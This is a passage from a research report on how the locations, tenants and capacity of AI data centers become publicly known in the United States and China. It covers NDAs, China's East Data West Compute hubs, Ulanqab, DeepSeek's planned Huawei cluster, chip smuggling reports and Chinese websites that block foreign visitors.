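How much of a site each tenant uses is even harder to learn than the tenants' names. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center can leave it unsure of both. If a cloud company has 300,000 chips on one campus and announces OpenAI as a customer there, OpenAI could be using 30,000 of the chips or all of them. Company filings rarely reveal the share, since they tend to report a customer's total spending rather than its use of each site.

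The tenant of Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, became known late. Amazon announced the campus under its own name in April 2024 and began building that year. In December it announced that it was building a very large cluster for Anthropic. In June 2025, when several buildings were already standing, The New York Times described the Indiana campus as built for that purpose. Local officials had never hidden Amazon's ownership, but county documents did not reveal Anthropic's involvement.

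This secrecy has no standard length. A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, told legislators that the city had known about a data center for over two years, but that residents learned of it only four months before the city approved it. Quartz reports that some NDAs last for years after the first proposal. The approvals eventually reveal the project, but nothing comparable forces anyone to disclose the tenant's identity.

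### Federal and military land

The federal government is also offering its own land for AI data centers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make sites available, and the Department of Energy named four, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on five of its bases. Foreign governments could read about these locations before anyone had chosen a developer.

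The disclosure rules on such land are somewhat different. A federal agency decides how to use it, so there may be no county zoning hearing. The agency normally has to review the environmental effects and publish the result, although Trump's order encouraged agencies to exempt data centers from full reviews. The generators still need air permits under the Clean Air Act. People who want the agency's records must use the federal Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material and confidential business information. The Defense Department can also withhold information that would reveal weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. It isn't obvious that this covers a private company's data center on leased military land.

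Secrecy has limits even at an intelligence agency's own site. The National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, does classified work, though it is not a frontier AI data center. Its location and power capacity of about 65 MW have been public since it was under construction. When a newspaper asked the city for the site's water bills, the agency objected that outsiders could use them to estimate the site's computing power. In 2014, a state records committee ordered the city to release the figures anyway.

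### Secrets from neighbors, rivals and foreign governments

The agency in Bluffdale was worried about foreign intelligence services, but developers who ask for NDAs generally give other reasons. Companies say they are protecting proprietary information, and towns say they are competing with other towns, according to Route Fifty (2025). The Uptime Institute (2026) adds that secrecy can get a developer better deals on land and subsidies, and let it make locations compete with each other. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, says his company's main reason is securities law. Its plans can move its share price, and an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules.

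Most of these reasons no longer apply once the developer has bought the land and announced the deal. A foreign government considering an attack has little use for the information before then, because there is nothing on the site to attack. It becomes interested when the chips arrive, by which time the location is public and the building is visible. Stacie McDonald, a consultant who helps developers communicate with residents, calls such projects the "worst kept secret ever" because the construction workers tell the whole town.

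An NDA is also a poor defense against spies. It lets a company sue an official who talks, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from reading the official's email. Records requests in Louisiana showed that elected officials had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, for data centers and other projects.

Secrecy about tenants matters more to a foreign government that wants to sabotage one developer's project, although companies usually mean to keep the names from competitors. But many people know a tenant's name, including engineers, lenders and lawyers at several companies, and they protect it as a commercial secret, not a military one. Companies will also disclose the name when they gain enough from it, as SpaceX did when it named Anthropic in the documents for its share sale.

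## Where does China build its AI data centers, and why?

China's central government has published a list of the places where it wants large data centers, as part of a state program called East Data, West Compute. Outsiders therefore know which regions to search before any company announces a site. In the United States, a developer chooses a site by comparing towns and negotiating with their officials, often in secret. It is only partly true that the Chinese program is moving the country's AI into remote western deserts, as many people imagine.

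### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In May 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the central bodies for the internet, industry and energy issued the founding plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, which named eight regions as national computing hubs. The plan called for large data centers to be concentrated in clusters inside the hubs, with at most two clusters in each hub that crosses provincial borders and one in each of the others. The agencies approved ten clusters in February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that the National Data Administration, founded in 2023, now does much of the coordination.

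| Hub | Clusters | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei province, near Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | The edge of Shanghai; Anhui province |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | In or near the two cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Southwestern hills |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab, northwest of Beijing |
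| Gansu | Qingyang | Northwestern interior |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | The edge of the Tengger Desert |

At least three of the eight hubs are in the rich east. Jin's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (2022) counts five hubs in the west, while Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) counts four in poorer regions. The counts differ on Chengdu-Chongqing, which is far inland but populous and developed.

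Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* also lists several clusters that are close to the cities they serve: Zhangjiakou, Shaoguan, Tianfu and the Shanghai cluster. A company building a 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) computing center in Zhangjiakou chose a site within an hour of Beijing by train, according to Caixin's *Chinese Industrial Hub Stakes Future on Green, High-Tech* (2025). Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates at 32,000 H100 equivalents, is in the same part of Hebei.

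The eight hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of July, according to official figures reported by Li and Yuan (2026) in *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths*. The national total was 2.45 million petaflops, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chinese officials often don't state the precision of the arithmetic, which can change the figure by a factor of two or more. If they assumed 16-bit arithmetic, as they did for a national total in 2025, the July total is equivalent to about 2.5 million H100 chips, a little over twice the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

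### How the government steers companies

Companies, some of them state-owned, pay for most of the construction. By August 2024 the government had invested 44 billion yuan in the program, out of more than 200 billion in total, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan*. Officials therefore rely mainly on permissions and prices to influence where companies build.

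At first, energy quotas gave the agencies especially strong influence over where data centers were built. Provinces had limits on their energy use, and a large data center needed part of the local allowance. In the founding plan, the agencies offered to help projects inside the clusters with quotas. They also told the hub regions to set entry standards for size, energy efficiency and the share of racks in use.

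Provinces add their own rules. Inner Mongolia's are in 内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a policy from the regional government's general office. New data centers with the equivalent of 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle be built in the Horinger cluster, and projects built elsewhere lose government support. Qualifying data centers get cheap electricity, at least 80 percent of it from renewable sources. New buildings must have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.2, meaning that for every 1.2 units of electricity a site draws, at least one reaches the computing equipment. The government also promises allocations of renewable power to AI projects that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000 petaflops.

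Officials use the same incentives to promote Chinese chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia for large facilities that use domestic chips, and a newer requirement that any data center with government support use only domestic chips. This helps outsiders guess which chips a data center contains if they know it was subsidized.

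In a December 2023 follow-up plan, five agencies called for the hubs to receive more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, China Daily reported. They also set network delay targets of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs. Local opposition has stopped projects in the United States but is a much smaller obstacle in China. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* attributes this to China's tight control of dissent, especially dissent about central government policy.

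### Which work can move inland

The founding plan sorts computing work by how long its users can wait. High-frequency trading, connected vehicles and virtual reality should stay in city data centers, with a one-way delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. Video calls, telemedicine and AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) can go to a cluster within 20 milliseconds. The planners wanted the four hubs in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia to prioritize work for which delay hardly matters, such as offline analysis and backups.

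Distant sites are well suited to training AI models because the developer sends the training data there once, and after that most of the traffic runs between chips in the same place. Distance matters less for inference than the planners assumed, at least for chatbots, whose users already wait a second or more for a full answer. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal could cover about 4,000 km of cable in 20 milliseconds. Indirect routes and switching equipment add to the delay, but the state newspaper 经济日报 (2023) reported a delay of only about 10 milliseconds from Guizhou to the Hong Kong region.

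The price of the connection can be a bigger problem. Hanso cites a rent of about 160,000 yuan a month for a private line carrying 1 gigabit per second, which can make up three quarters of the cost of some computing tasks. A company that has to move a lot of data back and forth may save nothing by using cheap electricity in western China.

Companies have not kept strictly to the planners' division. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin in 2026 that training was moving west for cheap energy while inference was moving east to be near users. But the energy company Envision has designed its new building in Ulanqab for inference, as a "token factory" that produces the output of language models. A site's region is therefore weak evidence about whether it trains models or serves them.

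### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has some of the best-documented data center growth in China. It is part of the Horinger cluster, although Horinger itself is near Hohhot, the regional capital. Ulanqab is 240 or 350 km from Beijing, depending on the source, and the train takes under two hours.

Ulanqab sought data centers long before the national program. It partnered with Huawei on one in 2013 and began laying direct fiber to Beijing in 2017, when its industrial park had very few companies, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). Data now make the round trip in 4.2 milliseconds, well under the planners' limit for city data centers, so data centers in Ulanqab can do nearly anything that those in Beijing can.

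Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the average temperature is 4.3°C, which saves on cooling. In Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, the Alibaba Cloud manager calls low electricity prices the most decisive factor in the company's choice of the city. He puts the saving at 5 billion yuan a year compared with other cities, for a site that Caixin reports as 1 GW. A site of that size uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so he must be comparing Ulanqab with places that charge around 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The saving would be smaller compared with most inland cities, but Ulanqab's power would still be cheap.

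Local authorities publish a surprising amount about the result. Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing*, gave their figures on October 28:

- Companies have signed 109 computing center projects, worth more than 700 billion yuan. At the end of 2025, Caixin's count was 84 projects.
- Builders have completed 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 are in operation.
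- The city's computing capacity is 190,000 petaflops, more than 90 percent of it for AI.
- In the high-tech zone, 22 projects are under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers.

Alibaba, Huawei, Apple, ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou, VNET and the cloud provider UCloud all have a presence in Ulanqab. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) describes an Apple Boulevard, an Alibaba Boulevard and a Huawei Boulevard in the zone. Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers, according to Caixin. Readers of the state press can therefore learn which companies are in Ulanqab, but they would still have to work out which buildings each one uses.

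### Announced, built and in use

Counting buildings is a risky way to measure Chinese capacity. More than a third of the 720,000 racks were not operating in October, so an analyst who assumed that every finished rack was running would overestimate the operating total by more than half.

The authorities' claim that 460,000 racks are in operation in Ulanqab is believable given the city's electricity use, if the city counts standard racks. A standard rack in Chinese plans is 2.5 kW, so 460,000 of them would have a capacity of 1,150 MW. According to Xinhua, Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and expects to use 9 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is an average of about 1,030 MW, including cooling, which fits well with 1,150 MW because data centers rarely run at full capacity.

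Many of those racks probably do not hold modern AI chips. Measured at 16-bit precision, 190,000 petaflops equals the computing power of roughly 190,000 H100 chips, or about 165 per megawatt of operating racks. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in the same city has about 560 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Either ordinary cloud servers and older chips use much of the power, or the official total is too low. An undercount may explain part of the gap, since VNET alone would account for almost two thirds of the city's total by Epoch AI's estimate. The 90 percent share for AI doesn't show how many racks hold AI chips, because it is a share of calculations, and one rack of AI chips can do as many calculations as a great many ordinary racks.

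Announced projects are even further from operation. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and that projects in operation in May 2026 made up 7.46 percent of that. Envision finished its Ulanqab building in August. The company says the building can hold a million chips and deliver at least 1 million petaflops, more than five times the city's current capacity. But The Next Web says Envision has not named the chips or the customers, or disclosed how much power the campus draws today. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) found that the AI developer DeepSeek had discussed a site of about 1 GW with local officials, but neither side had committed to it. DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment in the city.

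Inland China has long had empty data centers. In June 2022 Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said that filling them was one of the original aims of East Data, West Compute (杨 and 何, 2022, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*). Three years later, at least some places still had the problem. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34 to 41 percent of racks in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many western sites stored data but did little computing, so analysts joked about "East Data, West Storage". Local officials had built data centers to get subsidies, without a clear plan for finding customers. Zhongwei now pays builders incentives only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

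Those reports date from early 2025 and may not describe the clusters as they are now. Demand for AI has grown enormously since then, and Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that its Ulanqab facilities had already run out of room after late 2023. Ulanqab's spare racks may be idle more for lack of chips than for lack of customers, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and domestic factories cannot yet make up the difference. This is an inference, since neither the city nor the companies have explained why 260,000 racks are idle.

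### Was protection from attack a motive?

Moving important facilities inland has a military precedent in China. In 1964 the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam, and China's alliance with the Soviet Union had collapsed. That April, the Chinese military's General Staff warned in a report that too much industry was in a few large cities, where an enemy could bomb it. Mao Zedong responded with the Third Front, a campaign to build arms factories, steelworks and railways in the interior. The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), described the aim as an entire industrial system in a remote and strategically secure region. Planners called for factories to be dispersed, hidden and close to mountains, and they put some in caves.

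The data center program's published aims are different. When the program began in 2022, the NDRC said that eastern China was short of land and energy, that data centers had to fit the country's carbon goals, and that poorer regions would gain investment. NDRC officials compared the program to the projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country. The founding plan's passages on security cover networks, privacy and data leaks, and the plan does not mention war or physical attack.

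This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Third Front was secret at the time, and a government that wanted to protect data centers from bombing might not say so. The program's layout is better evidence. Third Front planners scattered and concealed factories, whereas the NDRC has told companies to gather in ten named clusters, which local governments advertise. Planners worried mainly about missiles would be unlikely to put dozens of data centers in one high-tech zone and name its streets after the tenants.

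China's data center regions only partly overlap with the Third Front. Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Sichuan were all part of it, but Inner Mongolia was largely left out because it was too exposed to a Soviet invasion. The comparison has limits, since a Chinese planner today would worry more about American forces in the Pacific, to which Inner Mongolia is less exposed than Shanghai.

Commercial reasons also explain the siting well, without a military motive. Huawei, Apple and Alibaba chose Ulanqab before the 2021 plan. Hanso, who writes for an Estonian defense think tank and watches for military uses of Chinese computing, attributes the westward move to renewable energy and low temperatures.

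There is better evidence that Chinese leaders now want strategic depth in general. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a "national strategic hinterland" and backups for key industries. This came three years after the founding plan, so it cannot show why the program began, but it could affect where the government supports new sites. The economic motives are documented, while protection from attack is an inference, and a fairly weak one for the original choice of hubs. An attacker would have to deal with the inland sites' greater distance from the coast whatever the reason for it.

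Guizhou has at least one data center inside a hill. Tencent began trial operation of its tunnel site in Gui'an in 2018, and Chinese accounts describe it as a highly protected center for storing the company's most important data. The rock also keeps temperatures steady, which is useful in peacetime. But Tencent built the site for storage and backup, before the boom in large AI models, and it is not typical even of Gui'an. Huawei's largest data center, in the same district, is a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower. The big new AI sites in Inner Mongolia are also above ground, in ordinary buildings that are faster to build and easier to cool than tunnels.

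### Chinese AI in other countries' data centers

Chinese companies do some of their AI work outside China. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but for years they generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. Malaysia became a favorite location, especially the state of Johor, next to Singapore. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding data to train a model on rented servers. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centers across Southeast Asia.

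These arrangements make it harder to tell whose AI project a data center serves. The building's owner, the chips' owner and the user may be companies from three different countries, and a list of data centers in China would omit the site. A Chinese AI project that a government wanted to stop by force might also be running in a country with no part in the dispute.

The United States now restricts the practice through a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. Some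 of the work may therefore return to sites such as Ulanqab, as far as chip supply allows. For the work that stays abroad, license applications should give the American government a document that identifies the user, which it seldom gets for data centers inside China.

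## What do Chinese sources reveal about these sites?

Chinese officials and companies publish a lot about data centers, mostly because rules require it or they want to attract investment. A foreign reader can often learn that a project exists, which county it is in and how large the developer wants it to be. It is harder to tell whether the site is operating, and harder still to tell who uses the chips. Since about 2022, some of the documents have also become hard to open from abroad.

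### What China publishes

| Material | What it usually reveals | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Investment filings and approvals | Existence, location, planned size and cost, the company building the site | Whether construction follows; the users |
| Energy and environmental reviews | Planned electricity use, backup and cooling equipment | The chips; the users |
| Tenders | Chip types and numbers, the buyer, sometimes the purpose | Most private purchases; whether the chips arrived |
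| Local statistics | Totals for a whole city | Individual sites |
| State media | Existence, developer, planned capacity, opening date | The customers; current power use |
| Job advertisements | A company's plans in a city, and roughly how far along they are | The exact site; usually its size |
| Filings by operators listed abroad | Capacity in service and under construction | Customers' names |

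A company that builds a data center in China with its own money usually doesn't need the government's permission to invest. Under rules in force since 2017, it files the project with local officials and gives the location, size, contents and total cost. Filing takes little effort, and the company doesn't have to show that it has customers or chips, though English-language reports may call a completed filing an approval. So while a filing is good evidence of a plan, it only weakly suggests that the data center will be built.

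The energy review is more demanding. National rules have required one for projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That averages only about 570 kilowatts, so the requirement covers any site large enough to interest a foreign government. Officials often publish the expected annual consumption with their decision, and an analyst can divide it by the 8,760 hours in a year to get the average power. A project expected to use 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year would draw about 114 MW on average. Environmental reviews can add details about diesel generators or the high-voltage substation, much as air permits do in the United States. Officials can complete both reviews without knowing who will use the chips.

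Tenders are better on that question because they name a buyer and sometimes give the chips' intended use. Chinese law requires competitive bidding for many purchases made with state money. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers in December 2025. It found that the air force's medical university in Xi'an had sought eight H200 chips to train a language model for medical AI and biosurveillance. A company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu province wanted 384 of them, in 48 servers, by the end of the year. In Hubei province, a company's regulatory filing described 128 servers for the state telecoms company China Unicom, which identified the user as well as the owner.

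These are small purchases. At eight chips per server, as in Binhai, the Hubei project would have about 1,000 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of the VNET campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which is equivalent to 123,000 H100s. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are among the most likely users of the largest sites, and they can generally buy chips without a public tender. A foreign reader may therefore find out more about a military university's purchase of eight chips than about the Ulanqab campus.

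State media report enthusiastically on the largest sites. When Envision opened its Ulanqab campus in August 2026, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gave the opening date, the floor area (120,000 square meters) and the planned capacity (2 GW). The article does not establish what the chips are being used for now. Envision stressed how many tokens the campus could produce, which suggests inference, but an outside expert quoted in the article talked about training a model on a million chips at once.

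Chinese news sites also collect announcements from local governments. According to 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026), Ulanqab signed 12 AI computing projects in August. The five with a published size add up to 6.3 GW, including 2 GW for VNET. That is about six times the average power that the city's whole computing industry expected to use in 2026, so most of it must be years away. Most of the companies behind these five projects rent out data center space, and the announcements don't identify their future tenants.

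VNET and GDS, another large operator, are listed on Nasdaq, so they file reports with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. They separate capacity in service from capacity under construction, which makes their reports some of the best Chinese evidence on whether sites are operating. They usually describe a large customer only by type, such as an internet company. Alibaba also files in the United States but, like Google, it doesn't have to list its data centers. Huawei and ByteDance are not listed on any stock exchange, so these filings contain little about them. Epoch AI names both companies, one only speculatively, as chip owners at Horinger and Ulanqab.

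### The chips planned for Xinjiang

Foreign readers can learn a lot about planned data centers from these documents. For *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, published in July 2025, Bloomberg analyzed investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. The United States had banned the sale of these chips to China without a license and had issued no licenses.

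The documents were fairly informative on the early questions about the sites. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. About 70 percent of the computing power was to go into a single compound in Xinjiang, and the plans specified H100 and H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the total would be about 115,000 H100e, slightly less than the estimate for the VNET campus.

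Chinese sources were less informative about progress. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply computing services. Reporters who visited Yiwu county in Xinjiang confirmed that construction was under way, but construction alone does not show what will be installed. They asked eight data center operators there for interviews. Some ignored the request or refused, and others agreed and then canceled at short notice.

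Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 banned Nvidia chips or would be able to, or that the smaller number believed to be in the country had gone to large central sites. The documents did not explain how the companies would obtain the chips, and the companies and officials declined to comment. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that two former senior Biden administration officials estimated the number in the country at about 25,000. The article's headline presents the plan as a completed purchase, although its text makes clear that Bloomberg had found no sign of one.

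Later reports make some smuggling credible, but on a smaller scale, and none of them shows that the Xinjiang compound got its chips. Reuters found H200 chips in Chinese laboratories, in groups of four or eight, and a June 2025 tender for a Xinjiang hub with more than 8,000 of them. The tender shows demand, but the supplier may never have delivered the chips. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on banned Nvidia chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies had installed the chips in data centers in other countries, then dismantled them and shipped them to China.

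The companies may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Many data centers in western China lacked customers, and a plan to use Nvidia's best chips would probably impress officials and customers more than a plan to use older ones. An analyst who added the 115,000 chips to China's computing capacity in 2025 would have been counting chips that were only planned.

The investigation was news to some American officials. Bloomberg spoke to people familiar with the US government's investigations into chip smuggling, and none of them had known about the construction in Xinjiang. Their work concerned banned chips in China, but they had apparently not seen the documents, which were public. They may not have had access to everything the intelligence agencies knew.

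### How DeepSeek's project became known

Most records of Chinese sites start with a building or a developer and omit the user. For DeepSeek's planned data center in Ulanqab, the user was known first, and details of the site followed over about five months.

In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* reported that the jobs covered a data center project from launch and construction to delivery and operation. A company that only rented servers would have had little need for such staff, so DeepSeek probably meant to build its own data center. The advertisements revealed the city and the likely user, but not the exact site or the chips it would use.

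At the end of July, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek wanted to add 1 GW of computing capacity in Ulanqab, partly in its own new buildings and partly by renting. Some of it was to start operating at the end of 2027 or early in 2028. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relayed the report and added that nobody yet knew which chips DeepSeek would use. It also described a DeepSeek job advertisement for people to help build a gigawatt-scale campus. The job could have been in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, so the advertisement supported the reported size better than the location. TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026) reported that in August DeepSeek was recruiting for data center planning, construction and testing in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab.

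In September, unnamed sources also described the chips and their purpose. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarizes another Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, if Huawei could make enough. Huawei announced the chip in 2025 with a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, roughly half that of an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal about 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates the same capacity for Huawei's Horinger campus, which has 170 MW of IT power, so DeepSeek's chips would probably use only part of the planned gigawatt.

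DeepSeek intended to use the first 160,000 chips for inference and had no current plans to train models on them. If the sources are right, the site would at first run a service for the public, which would make it the kind of facility that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to spare. A rival that knew only that a leading Chinese developer was building its own gigawatt data center might well assume that the developer would train its next model there.

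Even if the sources describe the plan correctly, DeepSeek may use the site differently by 2028. Huawei designed the 950DT for more demanding work than DeepSeek plans to give it, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*, and DeepSeek has already tried to train models on Huawei hardware. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* reports that DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia chips for training. If Huawei's chips or software improve, DeepSeek could train models at the site without altering the building. The plans for Ulanqab also don't help locate the Nvidia chips DeepSeek trains on now.

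DeepSeek has not confirmed that it plans to build the site, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. 快科技 nevertheless claimed in an October headline that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was investing 40 billion yuan in the city. The article's text shows that this figure was calculated by multiplying the reported number of chips by a reported price. Several articles about DeepSeek's project may rest on the same few unnamed people, so anyone collecting Chinese reports about data centers needs to look for the original source.

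### Websites that do not open abroad

Most Chinese project filings and reviews are on government websites, many of which do not load outside China. The best measurement of this is in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), by Vincent Brussee, a China researcher at Leiden University. In November 2025, he tested all 13,508 websites in China's official register of government sites through home internet connections in 14 places around the world, including Shanghai as a baseline. He tried each site three times from each place, allowing 15 seconds per attempt.

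From Shanghai, 91.3 percent of the websites opened normally, compared with about two thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan. From everywhere else, including the United States, fewer than half opened. The Netherlands had the lowest share, at 46.7 percent.

About half of the Chinese government websites in Brussee's tests failed to load, but most of these failures were probably not deliberate. He found that 1,125 sites, or 8.3 percent, explicitly blocked American users. He estimated that the true share could be about 10.5 percent, since some sites that failed to respond might also have blocked the request. Another 39 percent timed out, which he attributes mostly to poor connections inside China. In one example, a request from the Netherlands reached China quickly and then bounced between Chinese cities until it failed. Time-outs were also concentrated in a limited number of places, many of them far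 from the country's main internet gateways, which looks more like bad infrastructure than a policy of concealment.

Local governments handle much of the paperwork for data center projects, and their websites were harder to reach than those of national agencies. Anhui, whose city of Wuhu is one of the ten clusters in East Data, West Compute, was the first province to block foreign users consistently, starting in October 2022. Some government sites in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang also block foreign users. But Xinjiang and Ningxia did not have the widespread time-outs found in some other remote regions, so information about the western regions with large data centers is not always hard to reach.

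Brussee found no Chinese law or published policy that mentions such blocking, and he thinks local officials are responding to pressure from above. The central government inspects official websites every year. A leak of state secrets means automatic failure, which can hurt an official's career, but nobody checks whether the site opens abroad, so officials lose little by blocking foreigners. The motive appears to be security in a broad sense, which in China includes preventing foreigners from mining public data as well as stopping hackers. One website in Zhejiang province shows foreign visitors a notice that their address has been blocked because of a suspected attack, even when that address has never contacted the site before.

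He calls this circumstantial. The blocking in Anhui began a few months after a central directive about leaks, but the timing does not prove that the directive caused it. Some authorities have also lifted their blocks. Jiangxi province blocked foreign users from all its provincial websites in early 2025 but had stopped by November, although five of its cities continued. American government and military websites have also blocked users in China and Hong Kong.

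This kind of blocking affects academics, journalists and groups such as Epoch AI more than it affects governments. A foreign intelligence service with access to a computer in Shanghai can open any website that opens there. The restrictions therefore probably widen the gap between what the public knows about Chinese sites and what the American government can find out.

### Company databases and secrecy laws

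Finding out who owns a data center often means tracing an unfamiliar company to its shareholders. Commercial databases make this easy in China, but several have restricted foreign users. Brussee recounts that the company database Qichacha, the academic database CNKI and the financial data provider Wind all cut back foreign access in 2022 and 2023. Another company database, Aiqicha, shows visitors from outside mainland China a notice that laws and regulations prevent it from serving them for now. Foreign analysts may therefore find it harder to identify a shell company in Xinjiang than one in Louisiana, even when its ownership is on record.

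Some platforms require a Chinese phone number for access, which users can get only by showing identification. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report from the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, traces the phone rule to 2012 but finds that regulators began enforcing it much more strictly in 2021. Brussee coauthored the report, so the two studies are not fully independent.

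The MERICS researchers also found that the government was publishing less. The State Council, China's cabinet, released 88 percent of its top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. Documents about science and innovation became scarcer after 2017, and the science ministry never published the five-year innovation plan due in 2022. Courts published 63 percent fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020. That limits a source that has been valuable in the United States, where a lawsuit produced sworn evidence about the Colossus sites. Within two years of publication, 22 percent of the links to policy documents had stopped working. Officials had removed the document in only about 2 percent of cases, and most of the other links failed because a website was unavailable or had changed.

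China has a rough equivalent of American public-records laws. Its rules on open government information, in force nationwide since 2008, let citizens request documents that an agency has not published. The rules exempt internal procedures and do not cover Communist Party bodies, which make many of the important decisions. The exemptions are vaguer than in most European countries, and applicants have fewer ways to challenge a refusal.

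Several laws make it risky to collect or share what remains. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts transfers of "important data" out of the country, and online services with many users may have to face a security review if foreign governments could obtain such data. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that concern national security even if they are not state secrets. Since March 2023, companies that list abroad have needed approval before giving foreign banks or regulators anything that contains state secrets. VNET and GDS therefore face Chinese limits on what they can put in their American filings, although reporting megawatts has evidently been acceptable so far.

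Chinese officials are particularly concerned about aggregation, in which someone combines harmless facts into a sensitive whole. A 2018 analysis on the state secrets agency's website warned that big data was blurring the line between confidential and ordinary information, and discussed foreign open-source researchers at length. In 2022 the State Council told agencies to prevent leaks through aggregation, and regulations followed in 2024. Brussee notes that the law can treat information as a state secret even if officials did not mark it as one in advance. Matching a project filing with an energy review and a satellite image is this kind of aggregation. A foreign institute can do it safely from abroad, but a researcher in China who did it for a foreign client could be in serious trouble.

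Ulanqab advertises itself despite all this because the local government wants investors and gains from publicity. The officials who run its websites, however, are punished for leaks and gain nothing from foreign readers. MERICS expects China to keep publishing a lot, but to select it more carefully. Figures that make a city or a company look good, such as planned gigawatts, are the most likely to keep appearing. Foreign analysts will probably hear less about idle racks and chip shortages, which are less flattering.

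### Supercomputer rankings and rounded figures
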